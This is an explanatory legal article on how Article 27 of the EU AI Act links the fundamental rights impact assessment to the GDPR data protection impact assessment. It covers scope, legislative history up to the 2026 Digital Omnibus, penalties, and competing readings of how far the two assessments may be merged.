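# How Article 27 of the EU AI Act links the fundamental rights impact assessment to the GDPR data protection impact assessment

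## The two assessments and who must carry them out

Article 27 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) requires certain organisations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk AI system. Many of them must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires before risky processing of personal data. If the DPIA already meets one of the FRIA obligations, Article 27(4) lets the organisation refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This wording took effect on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced a 2024 sentence under which the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA.

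The AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the FRIA, meaning the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for the DPIA, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The same organisation is usually both. For example, a bank that uses purchased software to score loan applications is the deployer of the software and the controller of the applicants' data, while the company that developed and sold the software is the provider. But the legal tests differ, so an organisation has to check each duty separately. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form for both assessments, has one test for whether a DPIA is necessary and another for whether a FRIA is.

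### The data protection impact assessment

Under Article 35(1) of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a DPIA before starting any type of processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, given its nature, scope, context and purposes. The article mentions new technologies in particular, but the duty doesn't depend on AI. A city that films its whole centre must carry out a DPIA even if only a human guard ever looks at the footage.

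Article 35(3) names three situations that always call for one:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, on which the controller bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

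National data protection authorities publish lists of further operations that need a DPIA. For AI systems that score or rank people, the most important GDPR trigger for a DPIA is the evaluation of personal aspects. It applies even when the decision isn't fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on each score.

Under Article 35(7), the controller must cover at least four things in the document. It must describe the processing and its purposes. It must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, which in practice means asking whether the controller could get the same result with less data or less intrusion. It must also assess the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data it holds, and set out the measures it will take against those risks, including safeguards and security.

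The GDPR also requires a controller to ask for advice from its data protection officer (an in-house or external adviser on data protection), if it has one. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people whose data it would process, or their representatives. If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the controller's measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can extend this by six weeks. It can also use its ordinary powers, including banning the processing. Most DPIAs never reach an authority, because most controllers conclude that their measures reduce the risk enough.

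Police forces and other criminal justice authorities work under a parallel law, Directive (EU) 2016/680. Article 27 of that directive requires a DPIA under the same high-risk trigger as the GDPR. The DPIA must contain at least a general description of the processing, an assessment of the risks, and the measures against them, but unlike the GDPR, the directive does not expressly require an assessment of necessity and proportionality. National legislation implementing the directive can require more. Article 27(4) of the AI Act treats both kinds of DPIA alike, so a police force may draw on its DPIA under the directive when it writes a FRIA.

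### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The law firm Freshfields, in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* (2024), suggests that the DPIA inspired the FRIA, and the resemblance is easy to see. The FRIA's subject is wider, though. Where a DPIA concentrates on risks that arise from the use of personal data, Freshfields gives freedom of expression, access to justice and the right to good administration as examples of what a FRIA must also consider. Article 27(1) sets out six elements:

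- (a) a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period of time over which it intends to use the system, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information that the provider must supply under Article 13;
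- (e) a description of how the deployer will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
- (f) the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

For element (a), the bank would describe its loan approval procedure. For element (c), it would cover applicants and probably also groups the software may treat badly, such as recent migrants with short credit histories. For element (f), it would have to explain who at the bank can overrule a score and where a rejected applicant can complain.

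Nothing in this list requires the bank to consider whether it should use the system at all. A DPIA has to justify the processing as necessary and proportionate, whereas a FRIA has to describe the use, identify the risks and plan for what happens if they materialise. Article 27 also has no equivalent of the GDPR's provisions on the data protection officer's advice, seeking the views of those affected and prior consultation. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. That seems a fair reading of the text. The FRIA covers more rights than the DPIA, but its procedure is less demanding for the deployer.

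The FRIA is stricter than the DPIA in one respect, because Article 27(3) requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority (the national authority that supervises AI systems) of the results, however low the risks turn out to be. The deployer must attach the completed template, which the Commission has so far published only in draft. The only exception is that deployers may be exempt from notifying when an authority has used Article 46(1) to let a system onto the market before the usual conformity checks, for exceptional reasons such as public security. The notification is not a request for permission, since Article 27 does not tell the deployer to wait for a reply and gives the authority no deadline for one.

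The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on a FRIA it has already done or on an existing impact assessment by the provider, so a bank that brings the same software to a second branch need not start again. The Act doesn't define "similar", and a provider's assessment can hardly describe the deployer's own procedures or complaint channels. If the deployer later considers that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date, it must update the information. Similarly, under the GDPR, one DPIA can cover a set of similar operations with similar risks, and the controller must review it, where necessary, when the risk changes.

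### Which deployers owe a FRIA

Article 27 covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning that their intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical scanner, falls under Article 6(1), so a hospital that uses it does not have to carry out a FRIA.

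Within Annex III, the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 reform left the circle of deployers alone. Bodies governed by public law owe a FRIA, and so do private entities providing public services. These deployers owe it because of what they are, for nearly every use in the annex. Everyone else owes it only for two kinds of system:

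- systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud (point 5(b));
- systems for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons in life and health insurance (point 5(c)).

The limits of these two points are sharp. A lender that scores companies, or an insurer that prices car insurance, is outside them.

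The one exclusion is for point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The exclusion applies to the system, whichever organisation uses it. A municipal water company does not have to carry out an FRIA for an AI safety control on its pumps, but it must do so if it uses AI to filter job applications, because it is a public body and recruitment is in point 4.

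The Act doesn't define "private entities providing public services", so it can be hard to tell who counts. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links such entities to tasks in the public interest and lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas. On that description, a private clinic treating patients for the public health service counts. It is less clear whether a fee-paying language school or a commercial landlord does, because each works in a listed area but may also need public money, a public contract or some legal duty to serve everyone.

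It is also unclear which of the entity's systems need a FRIA. Suppose a private hospital uses AI to shortlist nurses. Article 27(1) applies to deployers that "are private entities providing public services" and doesn't require the system to be linked to the service. Read literally, it requires the hospital to carry out a FRIA for its recruitment software, although a private factory using the same software would not have to. One could argue for a narrower reading because the recital is about services that matter to individuals, and hiring nurses isn't a service to patients. But the literal reading is consistent with the treatment of public bodies, whose duty clearly covers recruitment, and a cautious hospital would follow it.

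The European Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the FRIA. An accompanying draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must conduct one (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). Until the Commission settles the text, a private school or landlord should treat the draft notice as an indication of the Commission's thinking, and even the final notice will not bind the courts.

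### Three cases

The bank that scores consumers for loans must carry out both assessments. Its system falls under point 5(b) of Annex III, so it must do a FRIA even though it is a private company with no public task. It also evaluates people systematically by automated means and bases lending decisions on the result, so it must do a DPIA under Article 35(3) of the GDPR. Much of the factual material will be the same in both.

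A private clothing retailer might use AI to sort job applications. Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, so the system is high-risk and the retailer has the ordinary duties of a deployer under Article 26 of the AI Act, such as assigning human oversight to competent people and telling applicants that it is using the system on them. But it does not have to carry out an FRIA, because it is not a public body, provides no public service, and does not use the system for credit or insurance. It will almost certainly have to carry out a DPIA, because it profiles applicants and decides on that basis whom to interview. Article 26(9) requires it to use the provider's information for the DPIA. The DPIA gives applicants some protection because it must consider risks to their rights and freedoms generally, including the risk of discrimination.

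A deployer that must carry out only a FRIA is harder to find, since most uses in Annex III involve judging identifiable people. One candidate is a municipal fire service that uses AI to decide which alarms its crews answer first. This use falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, and the fire service is a public body. If the system uses only signals from alarms in shops and public buildings, and holds nothing about callers or occupants, it may contain no personal data that could put anyone at high risk, so no DPIA would be needed. Yet the ranking can lead to deaths, and it can leave districts with older alarms waiting longer than others. The fire service would have to assess these risks in its FRIA without a DPIA to draw on.

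A deployer can also need a FRIA but no DPIA for a purely legal reason. Article 35(10) of the GDPR can release a controller from doing its own DPIA when the legislature already assessed the processing while adopting the law that authorises it. Article 27 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so a benefits agency released from its DPIA would still have to write its FRIA.

### When the duty begins

Controllers have had to carry out DPIAs since May 2018. The FRIA duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed Section 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which includes Article 27, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities. Pages written before the change, such as CECU's, still give the August 2026 date. The new Article 27(4) is already in force, but nobody has to write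 the assessment it governs yet.

Some deployers will have longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the starting date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation adds that the relevant date is that of the first unit of the same type and model. So a bank that starts in 2029 to use scoring software first sold in 2026, with its design unchanged, would seem to owe no FRIA, though the recital is written mainly with providers in mind. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design is unchanged. None of this affects the DPIA, which the bank must carry out however old the software is.

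### Penalties

A controller that skips a required DPIA faces a fine under Article 83(4) of the GDPR of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 99(4) of the AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of deployers' obligations, so skipping a required FRIA may also lead to a fine.

The text doesn't support this. Article 99(4) covers the obligations of deployers "pursuant to Article 26". The twelve paragraphs of Article 26 cover matters such as human oversight, monitoring, logs and informing workers, and none of them incorporates Article 27. The only impact assessment Article 26 mentions is the DPIA. No other item in Article 99(4) mentions Article 27 either. This tier of fines therefore doesn't apply to a deployer's failure to carry out a FRIA.

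Article 99(1) requires every member state to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, which include deployers. The penalty for a missing FRIA therefore depends on national law and may vary between countries. Under Article 99(8), each state also decides how far to fine its own public authorities, which matters a good deal because the duty is aimed largely at public bodies. Anyone with grounds to think that a deployer has broken the Act can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85.

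Deployers can still face EU-level fines under other provisions. Article 26(8) requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, and for most of them the entry must include a summary of the FRIA's findings. An authority with no FRIA will struggle to register properly, and failing to do so breaches Article 26. A deployer that gives an authority misleading answers about its FRIA risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99(5).

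The Digital Omnibus added another route to fines by allowing the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, to impose them at the Article 99(4) level for any infringement, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". That phrase supports the reading that the list omits some duties. But the AI Office can use this power against a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group, and only for certain systems, chiefly those built on the group's own general-purpose AI model or integrated into a very large online platform. The power could therefore cover a technology company, other than a regulated financial institution, that scores its customers' credit with a system built on its own model, but not an ordinary bank or town council using bought-in software.

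## How Article 27(4) was drafted and then replaced

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without a FRIA. Its draft focused mainly on providers, according to EIPA's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*, an analysis from a European training institute for public officials. Article 29 of the draft did, however, require users of high-risk systems (called deployers in the final Act) to use the provider's information when carrying out a DPIA, "where applicable". Lawrence-Archer observed in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (2023), a legal opinion from the law firm AWO, that "where applicable" implies some high-risk systems won't need a DPIA. The final Act keeps the rule in Article 26(9).

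The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2022 and didn't add a FRIA either. The European Parliament added one in June 2023, in a new Article 29a.

### Parliament's Article 29a

Lawrence-Archer's opinion reproduces Article 29a in an annex. The article applied to every deployer, public or private, of a system classed as high-risk under Article 6(2), except for systems in area 2 of Annex III (critical infrastructure). The clothing retailer that sorts job applications with AI would have had to carry out a FRIA under this text, but does not have to under the final Act.

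The assessment had nine elements. The deployer had to outline the purpose of the use, its geographic and temporal scope, and the people and groups likely to be affected. It had to verify that the use complied with fundamental rights law, and assess the foreseeable impact on those rights, the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people, and the foreseeable harm to the environment. It also had to write a detailed plan for mitigating the harms and describe its governance, including human oversight, complaints and redress.

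A deployer that couldn't produce such a plan could not use the system and had to tell the provider and the national supervisory authority. This made the FRIA a condition of deployment, at least on paper, although the deployer would have judged whether its own plan was good enough.

Parliament also wanted deployers to notify the supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders while carrying out the assessment. Deployers would have had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people likely to be affected, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, trade unions, employers' groups and data protection agencies. These bodies would have had six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises would have been exempt from these requirements, but not from the FRIA itself.

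Under paragraph 6, if the GDPR or the police directive already required the deployer to carry out a DPIA, the deployer had to conduct the FRIA "in conjunction with" it. Parliament didn't define the phrase, which could have meant a single document or two documents that one team prepared at the same time.

Paragraph 6 ended by requiring the deployer to publish the DPIA "as an addendum". This would have been a real change, because the GDPR doesn't require controllers to publish DPIAs and few do. It was also badly drafted, because it didn't match the limits in paragraph 5, which required only public authorities and "gatekeepers" (the large platforms that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act) to publish anything about their FRIAs, and then only a summary. A private bank might therefore have had to publish its DPIA as an addendum to a FRIA that it didn't have to publish. Wolters Kluwer's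 *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues*, a legal commentary from November 2023, said that whether such a deployer had to publish its FRIA seemed to depend on whether the GDPR required a DPIA. Lawrence-Archer adds in a footnote that Parliament's version of Article 29 asked for a summary of the DPIA to be published, which doesn't fit easily with paragraph 6.

### The dispute over duplication

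In summer 2023, CDT, a digital rights organisation, listed the FRIA among the issues that divided Parliament and the Council. The Kluwer article raised the practical concern that many organisations may lack the skills to understand the risks of a high-risk system and then assess them for each fundamental right.

Another objection was that the FRIA would duplicate existing duties, because a DPIA would already cover the risks to fundamental rights and other articles of the draft Act already made providers manage risks and report serious incidents. It is hard to establish who argued this. Lawrence-Archer attributes it only to "others". Avaaz (2023), a campaign group that favoured the FRIA and published the opinion on its website, called the objection a "complacent argument" in a briefing that September. Both accounts therefore come from the side that rejected it.

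Lawrence-Archer was also writing on a client's instructions, and the opinion firmly supports FRIAs. But Lawrence-Archer accepts that the four parts of a DPIA correspond to most of what Article 29a required. Lawrence-Archer also accepts that the GDPR arguably requires a DPIA to cover fundamental rights in general, because Article 35 refers to people's "rights and freedoms". Guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 supports this. Under that guidance, the phrase mainly concerns privacy and data protection, but may also cover rights such as free speech and non-discrimination.

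The opinion's case rests on the remaining gaps, most obviously that a DPIA is only required where a controller processes personal data. Lawrence-Archer gives the example of a police system that uses fully anonymised crime statistics to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol. It may send more officers to areas with larger ethnic minority populations, because earlier policing produced more drug convictions there, yet nobody would have to write a DPIA. In another example, a border agency predicts where unseaworthy migrant boats will appear, and people may drown if it tolerates too many missed predictions.

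These examples show the limits of the GDPR more clearly than the reach of the FRIA. Article 29a covered only the uses listed in Annex III, and at least one of Lawrence-Archer's other examples, a railway that raises fares when demand is high, doesn't obviously fall under any of them. If it falls outside them, neither assessment would have been required.

The two laws also define high risk differently. Lawrence-Archer treats an AI tool that only schedules job interviews as high-risk under the AI Act because it counts as recruitment software, but setting appointment times is unlikely to put anyone's rights at high risk under the GDPR. The point is sound, but the example may not hold under the final Act. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, and interview scheduling may well qualify. A second example, a safety component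 in a personal watercraft, fails because the component would be high-risk as part of a regulated product, and Article 29a didn't cover those systems.

Most of the disagreement is about what controllers do in practice. According to the opinion, a highly conscientious controller might assess every fundamental right in a DPIA, but most don't, and official guidance gives them little reason to. The French data protection authority's guidance illustrates risk with a bribed employee and illegitimate access to data. The Irish authority's examples include improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by algorithms. This evidence comes from a few countries' guidance, and Lawrence-Archer admits that it can't prove what DPIAs contain, because controllers rarely publish them and courts and regulators rarely examine their contents.

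The opinion also rejects the claim that the provider's duties made the FRIA redundant, because a provider can't foresee every use of its system. Software that predicts problem-solving ability might set the starting level in an online game, where little is at stake, or it might sort applicants for government jobs. Only the deployer knows how it will be used. Incident reports don't make up for this, because they come after the harm. Lawrence-Archer thought that doing the two assessments together, as Article 29a(6) required, would resolve the remaining overlap.

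### What the 2023 negotiations changed

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings known as trilogues. On 10 July 2023 Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, sent the member states a paper asking whether they could be flexible on the FRIA. Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* reported that the Council might agree, "subject to adjustments". By November it seems to have been in doubt whether the FRIA would cover the private sector. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, urged the negotiators to "keep private sector in the scope of FRIAs", as Parliament had originally proposed. The question stayed open until the fifth trilogue, which produced a deal in early December. A note from the Council of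 the EU (2023) lists the FRIA among twelve political topics for that meeting.

The compromise kept the FRIA but cut it back. It no longer applied to most private companies that use Annex III systems. The negotiators reduced its nine elements to six, removing the check on compliance with fundamental rights law, the general assessment of impact on those rights and the environmental assessment. Instead of providing a detailed mitigation plan, the deployer describes what it will do if the risks materialise.

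The final Act omits both the six-week consultation and the ban on deploying without an adequate plan. Part of the consultation idea remains in Recital 96, which says that deployers could involve stakeholders where appropriate. The registration duty for public authorities keeps part of Parliament's summary requirement.

None of these reports shows who proposed which cut. Parliament had written the longer text and the Council wanted adjustments, but Parliament's own negotiators may have offered some of the cuts in exchange for something else.

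The cuts also weaken part of Lawrence-Archer's case. The opinion compared the DPIA with Article 29a and counted broad consultation and the duty not to deploy, both absent from Article 27, among the FRIA's main advantages. Its points about personal data, the different thresholds and the explicit focus on fundamental rights still apply to the final law.

The sentence on the DPIA seems to have changed in two steps. On 13 December 2023, days after the political deal, Pandit (2023), a computer scientist at Dublin City University, posted a version of the FRIA provision to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. In this version, the rule applied if the obligation was "already met" through a DPIA, rather than if the deployer had to carry one out, as before. It still required the FRIA to be "conducted in conjunction with" the DPIA. If Pandit's draft was current, "shall complement" was added later,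 while officials were finalising the text.

Pandit's first impression was that the FRIA differed from a DPIA only in its AI-specific concepts and the requirement for human oversight. Pandit made this comparison quickly, while adapting a technical vocabulary from one assessment to the other, but it shows how close the shortened list had come to the DPIA.

The Act that Parliament and the Council signed in June 2024 kept the new condition but changed "conducted in conjunction with" to "shall complement". It no longer required publication of the DPIA.

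### The 2026 replacement

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 and left Article 27(4) as it was. To help deployers, it was instead preparing guidelines with a FRIA template, which it listed in the proposal among other documents in preparation.

The new wording came from Parliament. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted a joint report five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On 26 March the full European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments, including Amendment 38, which replaced Article 27(4) and included no justification. Its text was almost identical to the present law, except that the deployer "shall" reuse the DPIA in one of the two ways. The amendment's column for the existing text repeats part of the sentence by mistake, so the original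 Act is the better source for the 2024 wording.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. A working document dated the next day, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets out the three institutions' positions and the draft agreement in four columns. In the rows for Article 27(4), the Commission and Council columns are empty, and a note under the agreed text gives its origin as "EP Mandate". The agreed text makes only one change of substance to Parliament's version, replacing "shall" with "may".

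The document doesn't show who asked for this change or why. The negotiators left short remarks elsewhere in the table, for example that a change was linked to the broader debate on product legislation, but none here. One plausible reason is that "shall" would have forced a deployer to reuse its DPIA even when writing a new answer was easier.

The new paragraph 5 appears only in the fourth column, so it emerged during the talks, and again the document doesn't show who suggested it. The 2024 text already required the AI Office to develop a template questionnaire for the FRIA. The new text adds that the template must, where relevant, let deployers cross-refer to the DPIA or include parts of it.

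Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Article 1, point 13 of the amending regulation contains both new paragraphs, with minor changes in wording. The table compares the successive versions of the sentence on the DPIA.

| Version | Condition | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's Article 29a(6), June 2023 (never law) | The deployer is "already required to carry out" a DPIA | The FRIA "shall be conducted in conjunction with" the DPIA, which "shall be published as an addendum" |
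| Article 27(4), 2024 wording | "any of the obligations laid down in this Article is already met" through a DPIA | The FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA |
| Article 27(4), 2026 wording | Identical to 2024 | The deployer "may" either "include cross-references to the relevant sections" of the DPIA or "include relevant parts thereof" in the FRIA |

The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The 2024 wording was due to apply six days later, from 2 August, so it never bound any deployer. No court or authority could therefore rule on a deployer's compliance with it, and all commentary on "shall complement" concerns wording that never applied.

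The regulation has 47 recitals, the numbered statements in which EU legislators explain their reasons, but none of them explains the change to Article 27(4). Recital 2 comes closest, stating that consultations with stakeholders showed a need for measures to make compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection" for fundamental rights. In a dispute, a deployer that wanted to reuse as much of its DPIA as possible could cite the need for easier compliance, while someone challenging a thin FRIA could cite the words about protection.

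Recital 47 records that the legislators consulted the EU's data protection bodies, but this consultation didn't cover the new wording. The board of national data protection authorities (EDPB) and the supervisor for the EU's own institutions (EDPS) adopted their opinion, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, on 20 January 2026, two months before Parliament proposed the amendment, and it doesn't discuss Article 27. They warned in general terms against cutting administrative burdens at the expense of fundamental rights, and mentioned that the board was working with the Commission on joint guidelines, due later in 2026, on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact.

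In June 2026, European Digital Rights and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, commented on the new wording in a joint position, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They urged Parliament to reject the whole regulation but welcomed the survival of the FRIA "despite industry pressure to remove or replace" it. The three institutions evidently weren't persuaded by that pressure, since the four-column document shows no proposal to delete Article 27.

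The groups accepted cross-references where the DPIA "genuinely covers the same issue" and contains the necessary FRIA elements. They worried that a deployer might declare that its DPIA covers everything, refer to it, and never carry out a proper FRIA. Like Lawrence-Archer three years earlier, they argued that a good DPIA should consider all fundamental rights but that most controllers concentrate on data security. They added that DPIA methods may be poorly suited to identifying affected groups or assessing the setting in which a deployer uses the system. In their view, the final wording doesn't fully deal with this risk, so a great deal depends on the AI Office's template and guidance.

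## How far the two assessments may be merged

A bank that must write both a FRIA and a DPIA for its credit-scoring software will want to do the work only once. There are three ways to read what Article 27(4) allows:

- On the single-assessment reading, one integrated assessment can satisfy both laws.
- On the gap-filling reading, the DPIA is the base and the FRIA need only add what the DPIA lacks.
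- On the separate-assessments reading, the bank carries out two assessments, which may share material but must each be complete.

### Who holds each reading

Freshfields stated the single-assessment reading most clearly in June 2024, writing that deployers can carry out both the FRIA and the DPIA "within one assessment addressing the relevant aspects" of the two laws. The best textual argument for this reading is that neither law requires a separate document. Article 35(7) of the GDPR lists what a DPIA must contain "at least", so a controller can add more, and Article 27(1) of the AI Act lists the FRIA's elements without prescribing a format.

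The firm comes closer to the gap-filling reading in its next sentence, where it says a FRIA must complement a DPIA the deployer has already done. Foitzick's *The fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act*, a post for the law firm activeMind.legal, also supports this reading, under which a DPIA may cover some of the obligations in Article 27 and the deployer then adds the aspects specific to fundamental rights. The best argument for it is the phrase "already met", since a deployer that has met an obligation shouldn't have to meet it again.

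But Foitzick also writes that the two assessments "do not replace each other", which points towards the separate-assessments reading. European Digital Rights and its allies came closer to that reading in 2026, when they accepted cross-references only where the DPIA contains the necessary FRIA elements. Neither text requires each document to be complete without the other. The best argument for separate assessments is that Article 27(1) requires "an assessment consisting of" six elements, so a document that covers only three of them isn't the assessment the Act requires.

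Freshfields and Foitzick wrote short practical guides to the 2024 wording and didn't argue for their readings at length, so the case for each has to come mainly from the legislation.

### The 2024 wording

Under the 2024 wording, if the DPIA already met "any of the obligations laid down in this Article", the FRIA had to "complement" the DPIA.

A DPIA can't meet every obligation in Article 27, although a very thorough one could cover all six elements of the fundamental rights impact assessment. The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and the GDPR has no equivalent requirement. The phrase "any of the obligations" therefore supports the single-assessment reading less than it might seem to.

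The phrase "already met" in Article 27(4) assumes that the DPIA came first. This works when the fundamental rights impact assessment fills gaps in an existing DPIA, but it leaves open what a bank should do if it starts both assessments on the same day. The phrase also sets a standard for the DPIA, because one that mentions discrimination only in passing hasn't met the obligation to identify the specific risks of harm to each affected group.

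The word "complement" was the strongest support for the gap-filling reading, because a complement ordinarily supplies what is missing. If the bank's DPIA had covered the affected applicants and the risks to them, the bank could have argued that its FRIA needed to cover only matters such as the period of use, human oversight and complaints. But two complete documents can also complement each other, and the sentence didn't say that the deployer could leave anything out of the FRIA. The 2024 wording therefore favoured gap-filling but didn't settle the question.

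### The 2026 wording

The 2026 wording keeps the same condition, so the points about "any of the obligations" and "already met" still hold. It changes only the consequence. The FRIA may now refer to the DPIA or copy from it instead of having to complement it.

This makes clear that a deployer may reuse its DPIA but doesn't have to. It also clarifies what the FRIA itself should contain, which matters most for the gap-filling reading. A bank can still start from its DPIA and write new text only for the gaps, but its FRIA should now address all six elements, whether in new text, copied text or a reference to the DPIA.

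The new Article 27(5) suggests that a bank should not leave an FRIA answer blank, even where its DPIA has "already met" the obligation. The template must, where relevant, let deployers insert cross-references to the DPIA or parts of it, which would be rather pointless if they could leave those answers blank. On its own, the sentence saying that deployers "may" do either could be read as letting them do neither.

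The strictest version of the separate-assessments reading can't be right either. It requires the FRIA to be complete by itself, but Article 27(4) now expressly allows the FRIA to refer to another document. The best reading of the 2026 wording is a milder version, in which the FRIA must be complete once the reader has followed the references. In practice, this differs little from gap-filling done properly.

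The single-assessment reading is harder to judge. Cross-references imply two documents, but the deployer can instead include "relevant parts" of the DPIA in the FRIA, and Article 27(4) doesn't limit how many parts may be relevant. If a bank copied its whole DPIA into the FRIA, one file would contain everything that both laws require. The GDPR, not Article 27(4), determines whether that file also counts as the DPIA.

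A single document probably does count as both assessments. The GDPR prescribes what a DPIA must contain but not its layout, and the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines leave its structure and form to the controller. The procedures remain separate, however. The bank must still seek its data protection officer's advice under the GDPR and notify the market surveillance authority under the AI Act.

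The European Union's new text also mentions DPIAs under the GDPR and the police directive but, oddly, not those that EU agencies carry out under their own data protection law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725. Read literally, the text gives an EU agency no permission to reuse its DPIA. Yet it is hard to see what would stop an agency from copying its own analysis into its FRIA, so the permission to copy seems mainly to confirm what deployers could already do. The permission to cross-refer adds more, because without it an authority might reject a FRIA that answers a question by referring to the DPIA.

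### Whether a DPIA covers all fundamental rights

How much of its DPIA a bank can reuse in its FRIA depends on what the DPIA had to cover. Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms". A proper DPIA will already contain much of a FRIA if this phrase means all fundamental rights, but less if it chiefly means privacy.

The 2017 guidelines take a middle position, under which the phrase concerns "primarily" privacy and data protection but "may" also involve other rights, such as free speech, non-discrimination, liberty, and freedom of thought, movement, conscience and religion. The GDPR itself supports a broad reading. Article 1(2) says the regulation protects fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular" the right to data protection, and recital 75 lists discrimination, financial loss and other significant economic or social disadvantage among the harms that processing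 can cause.

The broad reading is better, at least for systems used to evaluate people. A DPIA for credit scoring that covered hacking and retention periods but not unfair refusals would miss the most obvious risk to applicants. But the words "primarily" and "may" give controllers some basis for a narrower DPIA, and Lawrence-Archer's evidence suggests that many rely on it.

Even a broad DPIA can fall short of a FRIA, partly because it concerns risks that come from processing personal data. If a court uses AI to research case law, its DPIA would cover the information about the parties that clerks type into the system. If the system misses an important precedent, a party's right to a fair trial may suffer, but the error has nothing to do with how the court handled that party's data.

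Second, the two laws cover different people. Article 35(7)(c) of the GDPR requires an assessment of the risks to "data subjects", the people whose data the controller processes. Article 27(1)(c) of the AI Act covers everyone likely to be affected by the system's use in the specific context. When a bank refuses a mortgage, the applicant's children may lose a home even though the bank holds no data about them. The FRIA has to cover these children, but the DPIA might not.

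The words "specific context" create another difficulty. According to a conference discussion reported in *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's June 2026 column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, DPIAs are more "horizontal", whereas FRIAs concern specific cases. A bank might have one DPIA for all its consumer lending, including mortgages, car loans and credit cards. That DPIA could satisfy the GDPR but be too general to meet element (c) or (d) for one scoring system.

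### Different supervisors and separate summaries

The bank's FRIA and DPIA will usually involve different authorities. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority for AI in financial services is normally the financial supervisor, and the bank must notify it of the FRIA's results. The data protection authority sees the DPIA only on request or when the bank has to consult it about a high remaining risk.

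This is a limited argument against the single-assessment reading. If the bank writes one document, it has to decide how much of it to send to the financial supervisor, and a DPIA may contain security details that the supervisor doesn't need. If the bank uses cross-references, the supervisor may receive a FRIA that refers to a document it doesn't have. Neither problem makes a joint document unlawful, but both are reasons to keep the parts separable.

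The same authority sometimes oversees both laws. Article 74(8) lets member states make their data protection authority the market surveillance authority for AI used in policing, migration and the courts. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor fills both roles, as recital 31 of the EU's amending regulation confirms. A police force may therefore answer to one authority for both assessments, but it still has separate duties under each law.

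The authorities can also share what they receive. Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation about high-risk systems. Under Recital 36 of the amending regulation, these bodies should send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which should answer without undue delay, but they keep any power they have to ask the operator directly. If a deployer describes the same risk as serious in its DPIA and minor in its FRIA, the two authorities may therefore compare the documents and find the inconsistency.

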